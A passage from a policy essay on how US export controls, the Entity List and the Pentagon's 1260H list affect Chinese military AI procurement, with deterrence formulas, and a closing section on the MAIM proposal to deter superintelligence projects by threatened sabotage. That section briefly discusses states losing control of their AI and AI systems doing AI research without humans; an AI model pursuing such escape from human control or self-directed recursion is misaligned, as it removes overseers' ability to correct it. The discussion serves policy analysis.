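Governments have mostly dealt with dealers one at a time. Sitonholy, a Chinese company and then an official Nvidia partner, won a contract in 2022 to supply processing chips to a PLA cyber unit. The Commerce Department sanctioned it only in 2024, for acquiring American items to support the PLA. Prosecution can damage a network more than a sanctions listing can. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) mentions an American operation that disrupted a $160 million chip-smuggling network in December 2025. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed requiring chips to be trackable, which would help only if the tracking still worked after several resales.

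### Parts found in drones

Investigators can prove from wreckage that a part reached a weapon, which they can't do from a procurement record. The UN Security Council put Qods, the Iranian maker of the Mohajer-6 drone, under sanctions in 2007. In 2022, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a Mohajer-6 and other Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine. Companies based in the United States had made 82 per cent of the components it documented. The US Treasury put the Russian maker of the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone on the SDN List in 2016. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, still found Western electronics in Orlan-10s used in the 2022 invasion.

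In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can select its own targets, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small AI computer, on a Chinese-made circuit board. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such finds, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia sells these modules widely for civilian robots and cameras.

Putting a drone maker on a sanctions list doesn't stop it from getting cheap parts that distributors sell in large numbers. Drone wreckage doesn't show what the parts cost or how many more drones the maker would have built without sanctions, so it can't establish whether sanctions slowed production. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have responded with a common list of the goods that Russian weapons makers need most, so that exporters know which orders to check. The list directs checks at parts rather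 than drone makers, but a manufacturer still can't follow every circuit board through a chain of distributors.

### Renting instead of buying

An organisation that rents computing power can use a restricted chip without owning it. If the chip is already in a Chinese data centre, renting it involves no shipment that customs officers could stop. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time to Paratera, a commercial computing company. Northwestern Polytechnical University signed five rental contracts in 2026. Two of them, at about 441,000 yuan each, gave it seven months' access to a server with eight H200s, for roughly what it later paid to buy a single H200.

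US export law was long unclear about whether Chinese companies could rent advanced chips located abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered chips that stayed in, for example, Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them, and chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply.

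The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also applies to chips that are already installed, so a foreign data centre must get permission before it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, even if the access goes through an intermediary.

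The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted would use about 2 per cent of that. The Bureau chose the threshold to stop Chinese companies from training very large models abroad. A data centre with a single small Chinese customer could stay far below it, even if that customer had links to the military.

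The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Bureau now claims that its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to the earlier advice, and notes that the Bureau had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate remote access. A data-centre company could use both facts to argue that the Bureau had exceeded its authority.

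### Models that are already trained

The PLA can also benefit from restricted chips without using any itself, by downloading an open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory trained on them. The download involves no American exporter, so putting a PLA unit on an export blacklist can't prevent it. Blacklisting the developer can't prevent it either once the model's files are public.

In January 2025 the United States created a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced AI models, but exempted models whose weights were public. The government never enforced the control and formally repealed it in its November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

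McFaul and Bresnick support the remaining remedy, which is to limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can train on. The Wire China cites research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, showing that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 per cent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024. Restricting training chips could weaken or delay the next model, but the PLA would keep every model already published.

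### Chinese chips, and whether sanctions speed them up

CSET searched the 2020 records for military contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips and found none. By 2026, according to McFaul and Bresnick, many PLA notices required domestic technology. American controls on finished chips only keep out foreign ones, so they have not failed when the PLA buys a Chinese chip. The United States and its allies have tried to slow Chinese chip production by restricting the sale of chip-making machines.

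Charles Sun argues that American restrictions strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. The restrictions make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese companies come to depend on domestic computing, which the state subsidises. Their dependence on subsidies gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities and to acquire new capabilities in any way they can, including by training on the outputs of American models. This leads to calls in Washington for tighter controls, and the process begins again.

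Some of the subsidies favour Chinese chips. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 per cent if it doesn't. On a bill of 10 million yuan, the company would pay 6 million for domestic computing and 7 million for foreign. Domestic computing could therefore cost almost 17 per cent more before the refund and still be no more expensive after it (0.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.17). A company that has rebuilt its software around Chinese chips would find it expensive to switch back to foreign ones.

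Sun also describes the case of Manus, an AI company founded in China that moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Chinese authorities barred its founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. The case is good evidence that Beijing can hold on to AI companies by force, but American sanctions had little to do with it.

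Bresnick (2026), one of the CSET researchers, argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing will keep subsidising domestic chips with or without US restrictions, because it identified its dependence on foreign chips as a weakness over a decade ago and knows that the United States could cut off supplies at any time. Chinese officials have told operators of domestic data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. As of June 2026, they had also not yet approved imports of the H200, although the United States had relaxed its controls on that chip.

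Chinese substitutes for restricted chips are scarce. Bresnick reports that Huawei will make only about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Together they will provide less than 1 per cent as much computing capacity as the chips its American competitors will produce. Chinese factories have to use older machines and an inefficient process. In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones and that the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

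Bresnick's argument is more convincing on timing. Sun concedes that China used similar subsidies for solar panels and electric cars, so it might well have subsidised AI chips without any American controls. He also accepts that his loop would break if Chinese companies could no longer train competitive models on domestic chips, though he doesn't think this has happened yet. But Sun is probably right that restrictions add to the pressure. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to make Huawei's chips work, and its engineers will find and fix problems they would otherwise have avoided. Sun doesn't measure how large this effect is, and a company can follow the state's general priorities without working for the PLA.

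A national chip shortage also needn't leave the military short. One per cent of Huawei's output would be 7,500 chips, hundreds of times what the PLA laboratory requested. If the state gave military users priority, commercial laboratories would run short first, and the PLA would be affected later, when those laboratories published weaker models. Even then, some military uses wouldn't suffer much. Bresnick notes that computer vision, which drones use to recognise targets, often doesn't need advanced chips. He calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time to prepare, and they seem unlikely to achieve much more than that.

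### Listing organisations or controlling the chip

If the United States restricted sales of a chip only to listed buyers in China, an American company could lawfully sell it to an unlisted Chinese dealer. If the dealer then resold it to a PLA laboratory, the resale would break American law, but probably nobody in the United States would notice. A control that covers the whole country requires a licence for the first sale, whatever name the buyer uses.

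Restricted chips also get past country-wide controls. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) describes 54 procurement records from seven months in which Tsinghua University, a leading centre of AI research in Beijing, kept acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September 2026, although the United States bans their export to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. Still, Chinese buyers would presumably have bought many more chips, at lower prices, if the trade had been legal.

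The main objection to controlling a chip for a whole country is that it harms more than military buyers. A hospital in Shanghai loses access along with a missile institute, and American companies lose sales to both. CSET warned in 2022 that even a nationwide embargo on AI chips had serious limitations and could damage American security and economic interests. A list of named organisations affects far fewer buyers, and it can cover ordinary goods, such as office computers, that no government would want to ban for all of China.

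The United States also requires American exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company, anywhere in the world, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). For these chips, at least, the requirement covers even unlisted subsidiaries such as Inspur Taiwan. Officials don't have to find each subsidiary for it to apply, though a dealer can still hide who is behind an order.

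For advanced AI chips, export controls on the chips themselves restrict military buyers more effectively than a blacklist of buyers. Few companies make the chips, each chip is expensive, and a Chinese military unit can find a new dealer faster than a committee can blacklist the old one. For ordinary goods, a blacklist is the only practical way to restrict a military buyer without stopping much of the trade with China. Neither method works well for the electronics in drones, which are too common to control everywhere and too easy to resell.

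In January 2026 the United States began to allow some H200 exports to China, case by case, but kept its separate restrictions on organisations on the Entity List. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the list, still bought four of the chips. Its dealers may not have used the new legal channel, since Beijing had withheld approval for large imports and Reuters found that small quantities were arriving by indirect routes. But if China lets in large numbers of H200s, dealers will be able to buy them lawfully within the country, and the Entity List will be the main control left to keep them from listed buyers.

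## When the threat of a listing deters

The threat of a listing can discourage military work even if the organisation could later find ways around the listing. A company deciding whether to bid for a PLA contract doesn't know how many suppliers and customers it would lose if it were listed, and may decide not to take the risk. But the threat gives the company a reason not to bid only if staying out makes a listing much less likely.

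### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that an organisation would gain *B* from a piece of military work. If it does the work, the government identifies it as a military supplier with probability *p*. If it abstains, the government wrongly identifies it anyway with probability *f*. The government lists an organisation that it has identified with probability *q*, and the listing costs that organisation *C*. (In the earlier comparison of punishment and denial, *p* was the chance that the project would succeed. Here *B* already allows for the risk of failure.)

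On average, the organisation gains *B* − *pqC* by doing the work and loses *fqC* by abstaining. Abstaining is the better choice if

−*fqC* > *B* − *pqC*,

which rearranges to

(*p* − *f*) × *q* × *C* > *B*.

The left-hand side is the extra loss the organisation can expect if it does the work. The table applies the condition to two imaginary organisations. The figures are invented, and money is in millions of yuan.

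| Organisation | *B* | *p* | *f* | *q* | *C* | (*p* − *f*)*qC* | Does the threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private exporter, clear criteria | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Same exporter, vague criteria | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | No |
| State institute with no foreign business | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | No |

The exporter has foreign customers and American suppliers, so a small military contract isn't worth the risk of a listing if refusing it keeps the company reasonably safe. Under vague criteria, that risk is 25 per cent if it signs and 23.5 per cent if it doesn't, so it has little reason to refuse.

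The threat of a listing could not deter the state institute, so only denial could hold it back. Even if the government always caught and listed it and never made a mistake, the institute would gain 20 million yuan and lose only 1 million.

Figures for these quantities are scarce. In the earlier Georgetown study, 8 per cent of the PLA's AI suppliers faced American restrictions. If we take that as a rough guess at *pq* and assume that *f* is zero, a listing would have to cost a company more than 12 times what it gained from the work to deter it. The average private vendor's contract in the later Georgetown study was worth about $170,000, so the loss would have to exceed $2.1 million if the whole price were profit. A company with substantial exports could easily lose that much, but a small firm that installs software for local customers might not have that much to lose.

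So a government can deter the exposed military suppliers without listing most suppliers, as long as it leaves the others alone. It also has to act fairly soon, because a manager who expects a listing in five years and discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year will count only 62 per cent of *C*.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

If a threat succeeds, the government never has to impose the sanction, so a record of imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that worked. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains why this omission could matter a great deal. Both sides lose trade under a sanction, so both have a reason to settle beforehand. A target that would rather give in than lose that trade should give in when it hears the threat. Imposed sanctions therefore fall mostly on targets that have decided to hold out.

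When Drezner wrote, the best-known study of sanctions put their success rate at 34 per cent for 1900 to 1990, and 24 per cent for those imposed after 1973. One critic reduced the figure to 5 per cent. But only five of the study's 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and its researchers coded four of those five as complete successes.

Threats over military matters are hard to count because both sides often keep them quiet. The target doesn't want to admit that it gave in, and the government making the threat may want to hide that it backed down. Drezner therefore studied American threats over trade, labour standards and the environment, which left a better public record. Many of these disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and the targets conceded significantly more in those cases than when it did impose them.

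Political scientists later built a dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), to include the missing cases. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. Not all 567 threats succeeded, since some governments dropped the matter. But *Sanction threats* (Morgan 2025) concludes that sanctions look much more useful once researchers count the threats as well.

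Another analysis of the TIES data, *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, found that threats worked much better when the sanction would cost the target more. Their advantage over imposed sanctions grew when uncertainty was lower and when backing down would hurt leaders more politically at home. This fits the deterrence condition well, since that condition is easier to meet when *C* is large, the link between conduct and punishment is clear, and *q* is high.

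These cases still differ greatly from that of a Chinese AI laboratory. Every target in TIES is a country or the European Union, and nearly half the cases are trade disputes. The researchers also deliberately left out most standing threats, such as an American law imposing sanctions on any country that explodes a nuclear device, because most countries would never have exploded one anyway, and counting each of them as a success would make threats look far too effective. The Entity List poses the same problem, because a laboratory that never wanted a PLA contract was not deterred from seeking one.

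Drezner's argument shows why we can't learn from the record of listed companies whether the threat of a listing deters. Suppose 100 companies consider a military contract, 80 refuse because they fear a listing, and the government lists the other 20, of which two then stop. An economist who studied only the listed companies would find a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy had changed 82 of the 100 decisions. The economist's data would be the same if the 80 had refused for other reasons.

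No AI company appears to have said publicly that it turned down military work for fear of a listing, and there is no well-documented case of one doing so. A Chinese company would have good reason to keep such a refusal quiet, since its government might see the refusal as disloyal. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that deterrence fails, but the theoretical possibility of hidden refusals does not justify assuming there have been many.

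The companies that the Pentagon listed in June 2026 provide little evidence either. None of those Ynetnews quotes said it would give up military work, but a company that denies doing any could hardly say that. Alibaba said the listing would not affect its ability to do business "in the U.S. or anywhere in the world", but stressed the harm when it later sued. It had reason to reassure investors in June and to convince a judge later, so neither statement is a good guide to *C*.

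Procurement records could provide a better test. If companies with large foreign sales stopped bidding for PLA contracts after a well-publicised listing, while similar companies without foreign sales kept bidding, fear of a listing would be a plausible reason.

### DeepSeek and the unpublished names

In 2025, the committee that decides on additions to the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published none of those names. A senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in South-East Asia.

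Officials had also picked out Chinese companies that make drones and robot dogs for the PLA as possible targets. Others were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland. Several of the sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of the list, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. The department didn't say directly why it had stopped.

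The sources are anonymous, but anyone can check that the additions stopped. Koren and Spicher calculated in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that the Commerce Department added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It added none in the eight months after October 2025, a period in which the old pace would have produced about seven rounds. The department kept enforcing the existing list, and six of its seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 concerned Entity List violations. Unlisted companies therefore had much less to fear than those already on the list.

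The less often the department publishes the names the committee approves, the clearer the criteria must be for the threat to deter. *q* is the chance that the committee approves a name multiplied by the chance that the department then publishes it. Suppose the first is 80 per cent and the second has fallen to 10 per cent, which makes *q* 8 per cent. If *f* was 0.1, the exporter in the table would expect to lose an extra 3.2 million yuan by taking the contract, and the threat would still deter it. If the criteria were somewhat vaguer and *f* was 0.3, the expected extra loss would be only 1.6 million yuan, and the company would sign.

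By Drezner's logic, holding the names back may deter DeepSeek, since the company has more to lose from a listing before it happens than after. But DeepSeek would need to know what it had to stop doing, and there is no sign that anyone told it. If the reported reason for the delay is right, whether DeepSeek was listed depended on relations between Washington and Beijing, which it could hardly improve by refusing military work.

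The pause ended on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six linked companies, including Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that the listing followed a scandal over Nvidia's ties with Megaspeed and a public complaint by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the Commerce Department had not yet acted.

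DeepSeek and CXMT were not among the seven, even though members of Congress from both parties had criticised the department over Chinese companies it had not listed. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, had urged the department to deny CXMT American technology, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*.

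The Megaspeed case shows that *q* isn't zero. It is poor evidence that the department had gone back to listing companies routinely, because few companies will attract so much publicity. All seven new entries are also outside China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated ground for the listing, a "significant risk" of diverting advanced chips. A cloud company could pose such a risk without having diverted any chips, so a rival in Malaysia would learn from the case that it could be listed, but not how to avoid it.

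### The list the Pentagon withdrew

In February 2026, during the same thaw, the Pentagon posted a new version of its 1260H list and withdrew it the same day. President Trump was then preparing to visit Xi Jinping in Beijing, a trip he made in May. The Pentagon said it had taken the list down to review it for updates, according to the Hindustan Times. That may be true, but the timing made it look as if diplomacy had taken priority.

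The withdrawn version had dropped the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, a change that critics of China in Washington strongly opposed. The version published in June restored both. The delay therefore led to a harsher list for these two companies, and a company would be wrong to take the episode as a sign of leniency. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought the administration was using the weeks after the summit to apply pressure while leaving time for tempers to cool before a possible visit by Xi.

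The Pentagon's threat is thus fairly credible, but the consequences of being listed are mild. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Tencent, which owns WeChat, could buy 150,000 of them, though it had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025. The approvals also covered 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, which the Pentagon didn't list until June. It isn't clear how many of the chips reached China, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200s there.

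Deterrence depends on the product of *q* and *C*. In 2026, the American government readily added companies to the list with mild consequences, but for most of the year it added none to the list that could seriously harm a Chinese AI company. A company might reasonably fear that being on the Pentagon's list would lead to something worse, but Tencent's chip approvals would have reassured it.

### Retaliation and rare earths

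China responded to the Pentagon's June list two weeks later. Its commerce ministry put Red Cat, Teal Drones and eight other US firms under export control, and on the same day its finance ministry barred Chinese government buyers from buying the products of 46 American companies. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) names Lockheed Martin and parts of Raytheon and Boeing among the 46. The ban doesn't apply to goods made by American-funded companies in China.

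American arms makers presumably sell very little to the Chinese government, so the finance ministry's ban looks largely symbolic. The export controls could hurt more. The ten companies include IMSAR, which makes radar for reconnaissance, and Jaia Robotics, which makes underwater drones, and both may depend on Chinese parts. They also include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which could help the United States depend less on Chinese minerals.

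These measures are unlikely to deter the companies themselves. Military drones are a large part of Red Cat's business, so *B* is high for it. The company also can't tell what would get it off the list. The commerce ministry linked the decision to the American government's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). A Chinese military commentator pointed instead to the companies' dealings with Taiwan, which the ministry's announcement didn't mention. On the ministry's account, Red Cat would have faced the same controls even if it had never sold a drone to Taiwan.

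The measures make more sense as a threat to Washington. The US government will list a Chinese company only if it thinks the listing is worth more than it costs, or

*V* > *S* + *r* × *R*,

where *V* is the value of the listing to the government, *S* the sales that American suppliers lose, *r* the chance that China retaliates and *R* the damage the retaliation does. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that defence, car and chip companies need, so *R* can be very large. Suppose that *V* is 10, *S* is 1, *r* is 20 per cent and *R* is 100. The expected cost is 21, and the government leaves the company alone. If new mines and stockpiles reduced *R* to 30, the expected cost would be 7 and the listing would go ahead.

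Rare-earth dependence therefore lowers *q* for every Chinese company, whether or not it helps the PLA. For example, Koren and Spicher estimate that the affiliates rule extended restrictions to about 20,000 companies in China, but Washington suspended it within weeks in return for access to the minerals. New sources of rare earths might do more to restore the threat of a listing than listing another hundred organisations.

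The two governments are now trading listings directly. In November 2026, China extended by two months its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and of trade and investment bans on 11 others (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). It had imposed both sets of measures in April 2025. The suspensions run out in January 2027, at about the same time as the American pause on the affiliates rule. Until then, the trade talks are a better guide than the listing criteria for a laboratory weighing the risk of accepting a PLA contract.

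A government can list companies despite the risk of retaliation, as the Pentagon did in June. It may need to do so occasionally because, as Morgan argued in The New York Times (2022), enforcing sanctions can make later threats more credible even when the sanctions fail. Listing Chinese companies exposes a government to much more harm than listing companies from a country that supplies nothing essential.

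### When the organisation has no choice

The deterrence condition assumes that the organisation can refuse. Suppose its own government orders the work and would punish a refusal with a loss of *D*, by withdrawing licences or subsidies, for example. The condition becomes

(*p* − *f*) × *q* × *C* > *B* + *D*.

In the table, an exporter that takes the contract under clear criteria has an expected loss of 20 million yuan and a gain of 2 million, so a penalty of just over 18 million for refusing would make it accept. Beijing could easily threaten a private company with more than that. It barred the founders of Manus from leaving the country, which suggests that it would make such a threat if the matter was important enough. The director of a PLA institute can't refuse such work.

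Organisations chose to bid for most of the AI work in the Georgetown data, so a company that feared a listing could quietly stay away. The threat of a listing is most likely to deter these voluntary suppliers, but it becomes less likely to do so as the work becomes more important to the state.

Even if the threat deters a supplier, the project may continue. If an exporter refuses the work, the PLA could raise the exporter's profit from 2 million yuan to more than 20 million, but hiring a company without foreign customers would probably be cheaper. The PLA would still get its software, perhaps later or of lower quality. The threat slows the PLA only if the companies with the most to lose abroad are also much better at the work than the rest. This is plausible for developers of large general models, unless they publish the models, but less so for firms that adapt those models for a headquarters.

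The threat of a listing can stop work that a government has ordered only if it changes that government's mind. The loss of one company's foreign business is unlikely to do that.

### A promise to those who refuse

A threat to punish an organisation for military work deters it only if it comes with a promise not to punish the organisation if it avoids such work. Strategists call this promise assurance. In the deterrence condition, assurance lowers *f*, the chance that the government identifies an innocent organisation as a military supplier. A laboratory that believes the United States will eventually list every capable Chinese developer has no reason to turn away the PLA.

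Assurance matters even more after a listing. An organisation already on the Entity List has less to lose from its next military contract. It will stop only if

(*s* − *t*) × *K* > *B*,

where *s* is its chance of removal if it stops, *t* its chance if it carries on, and *K* what it would gain from removal. If removal is equally unlikely either way, the left-hand side is zero and the listing gives it no reason to change.

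The United States listed Zhipu for its AI research, but the listing didn't stop the company from developing powerful models. A company can't easily get off the list by changing its conduct when the stated offence is its main business. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, stated in November that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. An American developer had judged the model's ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The model's release doesn't prove that Zhipu works for the PLA.

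Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes a case in which the Commerce Department removed a Chinese organisation from its list, partly because of commitments to better export compliance. The department concluded that the organisation no longer posed a significant risk. The case shows that the department can accept commitments as grounds for removal, although promising to handle American goods properly is easier than giving up a military customer. The Pentagon also removed about ten companies in June, saying they no longer qualified for listing, but this doesn't show that any of them had changed its conduct.

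A better removal procedure would state in advance what a listed laboratory must do to get off the list. The laboratory might have to end its PLA contracts, take no new ones for three years, and let an outside auditor examine its accounts and largest computing projects. If it complied, the government would remove it by a fixed date unless officials had new evidence. The government could also let unlisted companies ask whether a planned contract would put them at risk of being listed. Under the present Entity List procedure, a single department can block a removal, so no official can promise one with much confidence.

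A laboratory could cheat by ending its contracts on paper and continuing the work through an intermediary, and the secrecy of Chinese procurement would make this hard to detect. Beijing might also refuse to let a foreign auditor in. Removal with conditions would therefore suit a commercial developer with foreign investors and published accounts much better than a defence university. The government could reduce the risk by lifting restrictions in stages, starting with ordinary office equipment and ending with advanced chips.

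Trading listings for minerals weakens the threat of listing and also the assurance that complying will keep a laboratory off the list or get it removed. If the United States removed a laboratory as part of a trade deal, others would learn that Beijing's bargaining power protects them better than refusing military work. If it kept a laboratory on the list as a bargaining chip after the laboratory had met every condition, they would learn that meeting the conditions does not lead to removal.

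## Threats to disable AI projects

Some strategists propose that governments threaten to disable AI projects or the data centres where they run, whereas a sanctions listing only makes military work more expensive. Such a threat is mostly deterrence by denial, so in principle it could deter even a state institute with no foreign business to lose.

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state of affairs in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects that would give one side dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets it out. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

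"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with superintelligence in mind, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MAIM would not apply to most of the military AI that the PLA advertises for, such as translation software or systems that steer drones. The paper also encourages governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

### How mutual sabotage is meant to work

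Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop weapons faster than its rivals could respond. It might learn to locate their nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build a shield against their missiles, and then nobody could resist it. If the state lost control of its AI instead, everyone would be in danger. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that a state seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", and so will hold back.

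"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe actions a state could take to stop a rival's AI project. The first is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the same sites, and finally threats to assets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down, and according to the paper, physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

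Such a standoff could easily go wrong, so they also propose ways to keep it stable. Each side should know the other's escalation ladder and its readiness to use it. Governments should stop chip smuggling, because a reckless regime with many chips might ignore the threat. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally. Governments should also accept inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. The standoff is supposed to last only until states can verify each other's restraint.

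Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the premise about dominance rests on reasoning alone. Wildeford and Delaney doubted it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025). They pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal an American model, and that nuclear powers could protect their weapons against AI-enabled attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems did AI research by themselves. In support, they quote forecasts by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell AI, but a cautious government might not want to assume the forecasts are wrong.

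The claim that states will sabotage such projects is also an inference from their interests. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* why, apart from export controls, we don't already see states threatening or sabotaging AI projects. Perhaps the sabotage is secret, or current AI doesn't frighten governments enough.

### Seeing the decisive work

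A government has to know which project to stop. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025, partly because it cost much less than American models. Spies could also raise a false alarm. If China were stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might conclude that it was close to superintelligence and recommend an attack.

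If dangerous projects are rare, even good analysts will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 50 large AI projects and one of them is a bid for dominance. Its rival's analysts recognise the dangerous one 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect each of the others 10 per cent of the time. On average they will raise 4.9 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about 84 per cent of their alarms will be wrong.

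Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility into rivals' AI projects makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that rivals would misjudge each other even without MAIM, and that inspections would help prevent this. They add that leading AI projects are easy to spy on for now because most laboratories have lax security.

This is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't show how to get them. Abecassis notes that the proposal is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, describe another difficulty in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A laboratory's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch the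 work and sabotage it.

### An unclear red line

Even a government that could see everything in its rivals' AI projects would have to decide when to act. Abecassis argues that AI abilities improve together, so a model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Wildeford and Delaney think a state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none would justify an attack. For example, if AI systems did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 80 per cent the next, it would be hard to say when a rival should have acted.

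Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which huge numbers of AI systems develop the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis thinks this may be too late, because such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections. No one has observed a full recursion, so both estimates are forecasts.

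They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it seems, because we don't know whether anyone would have attacked the grid without the threat. A blackout is also obvious to everyone, but a rival might not notice if a company stopped using human researchers.

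### Stopping a project or delaying it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model, and an attacker would struggle to reach equipment spread over many sites. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but he has not seen this halt AI development. He calls this a limited sample. The results of such games also depend on the assumptions of the people who design and play them.

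Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may give it little reason to stop.

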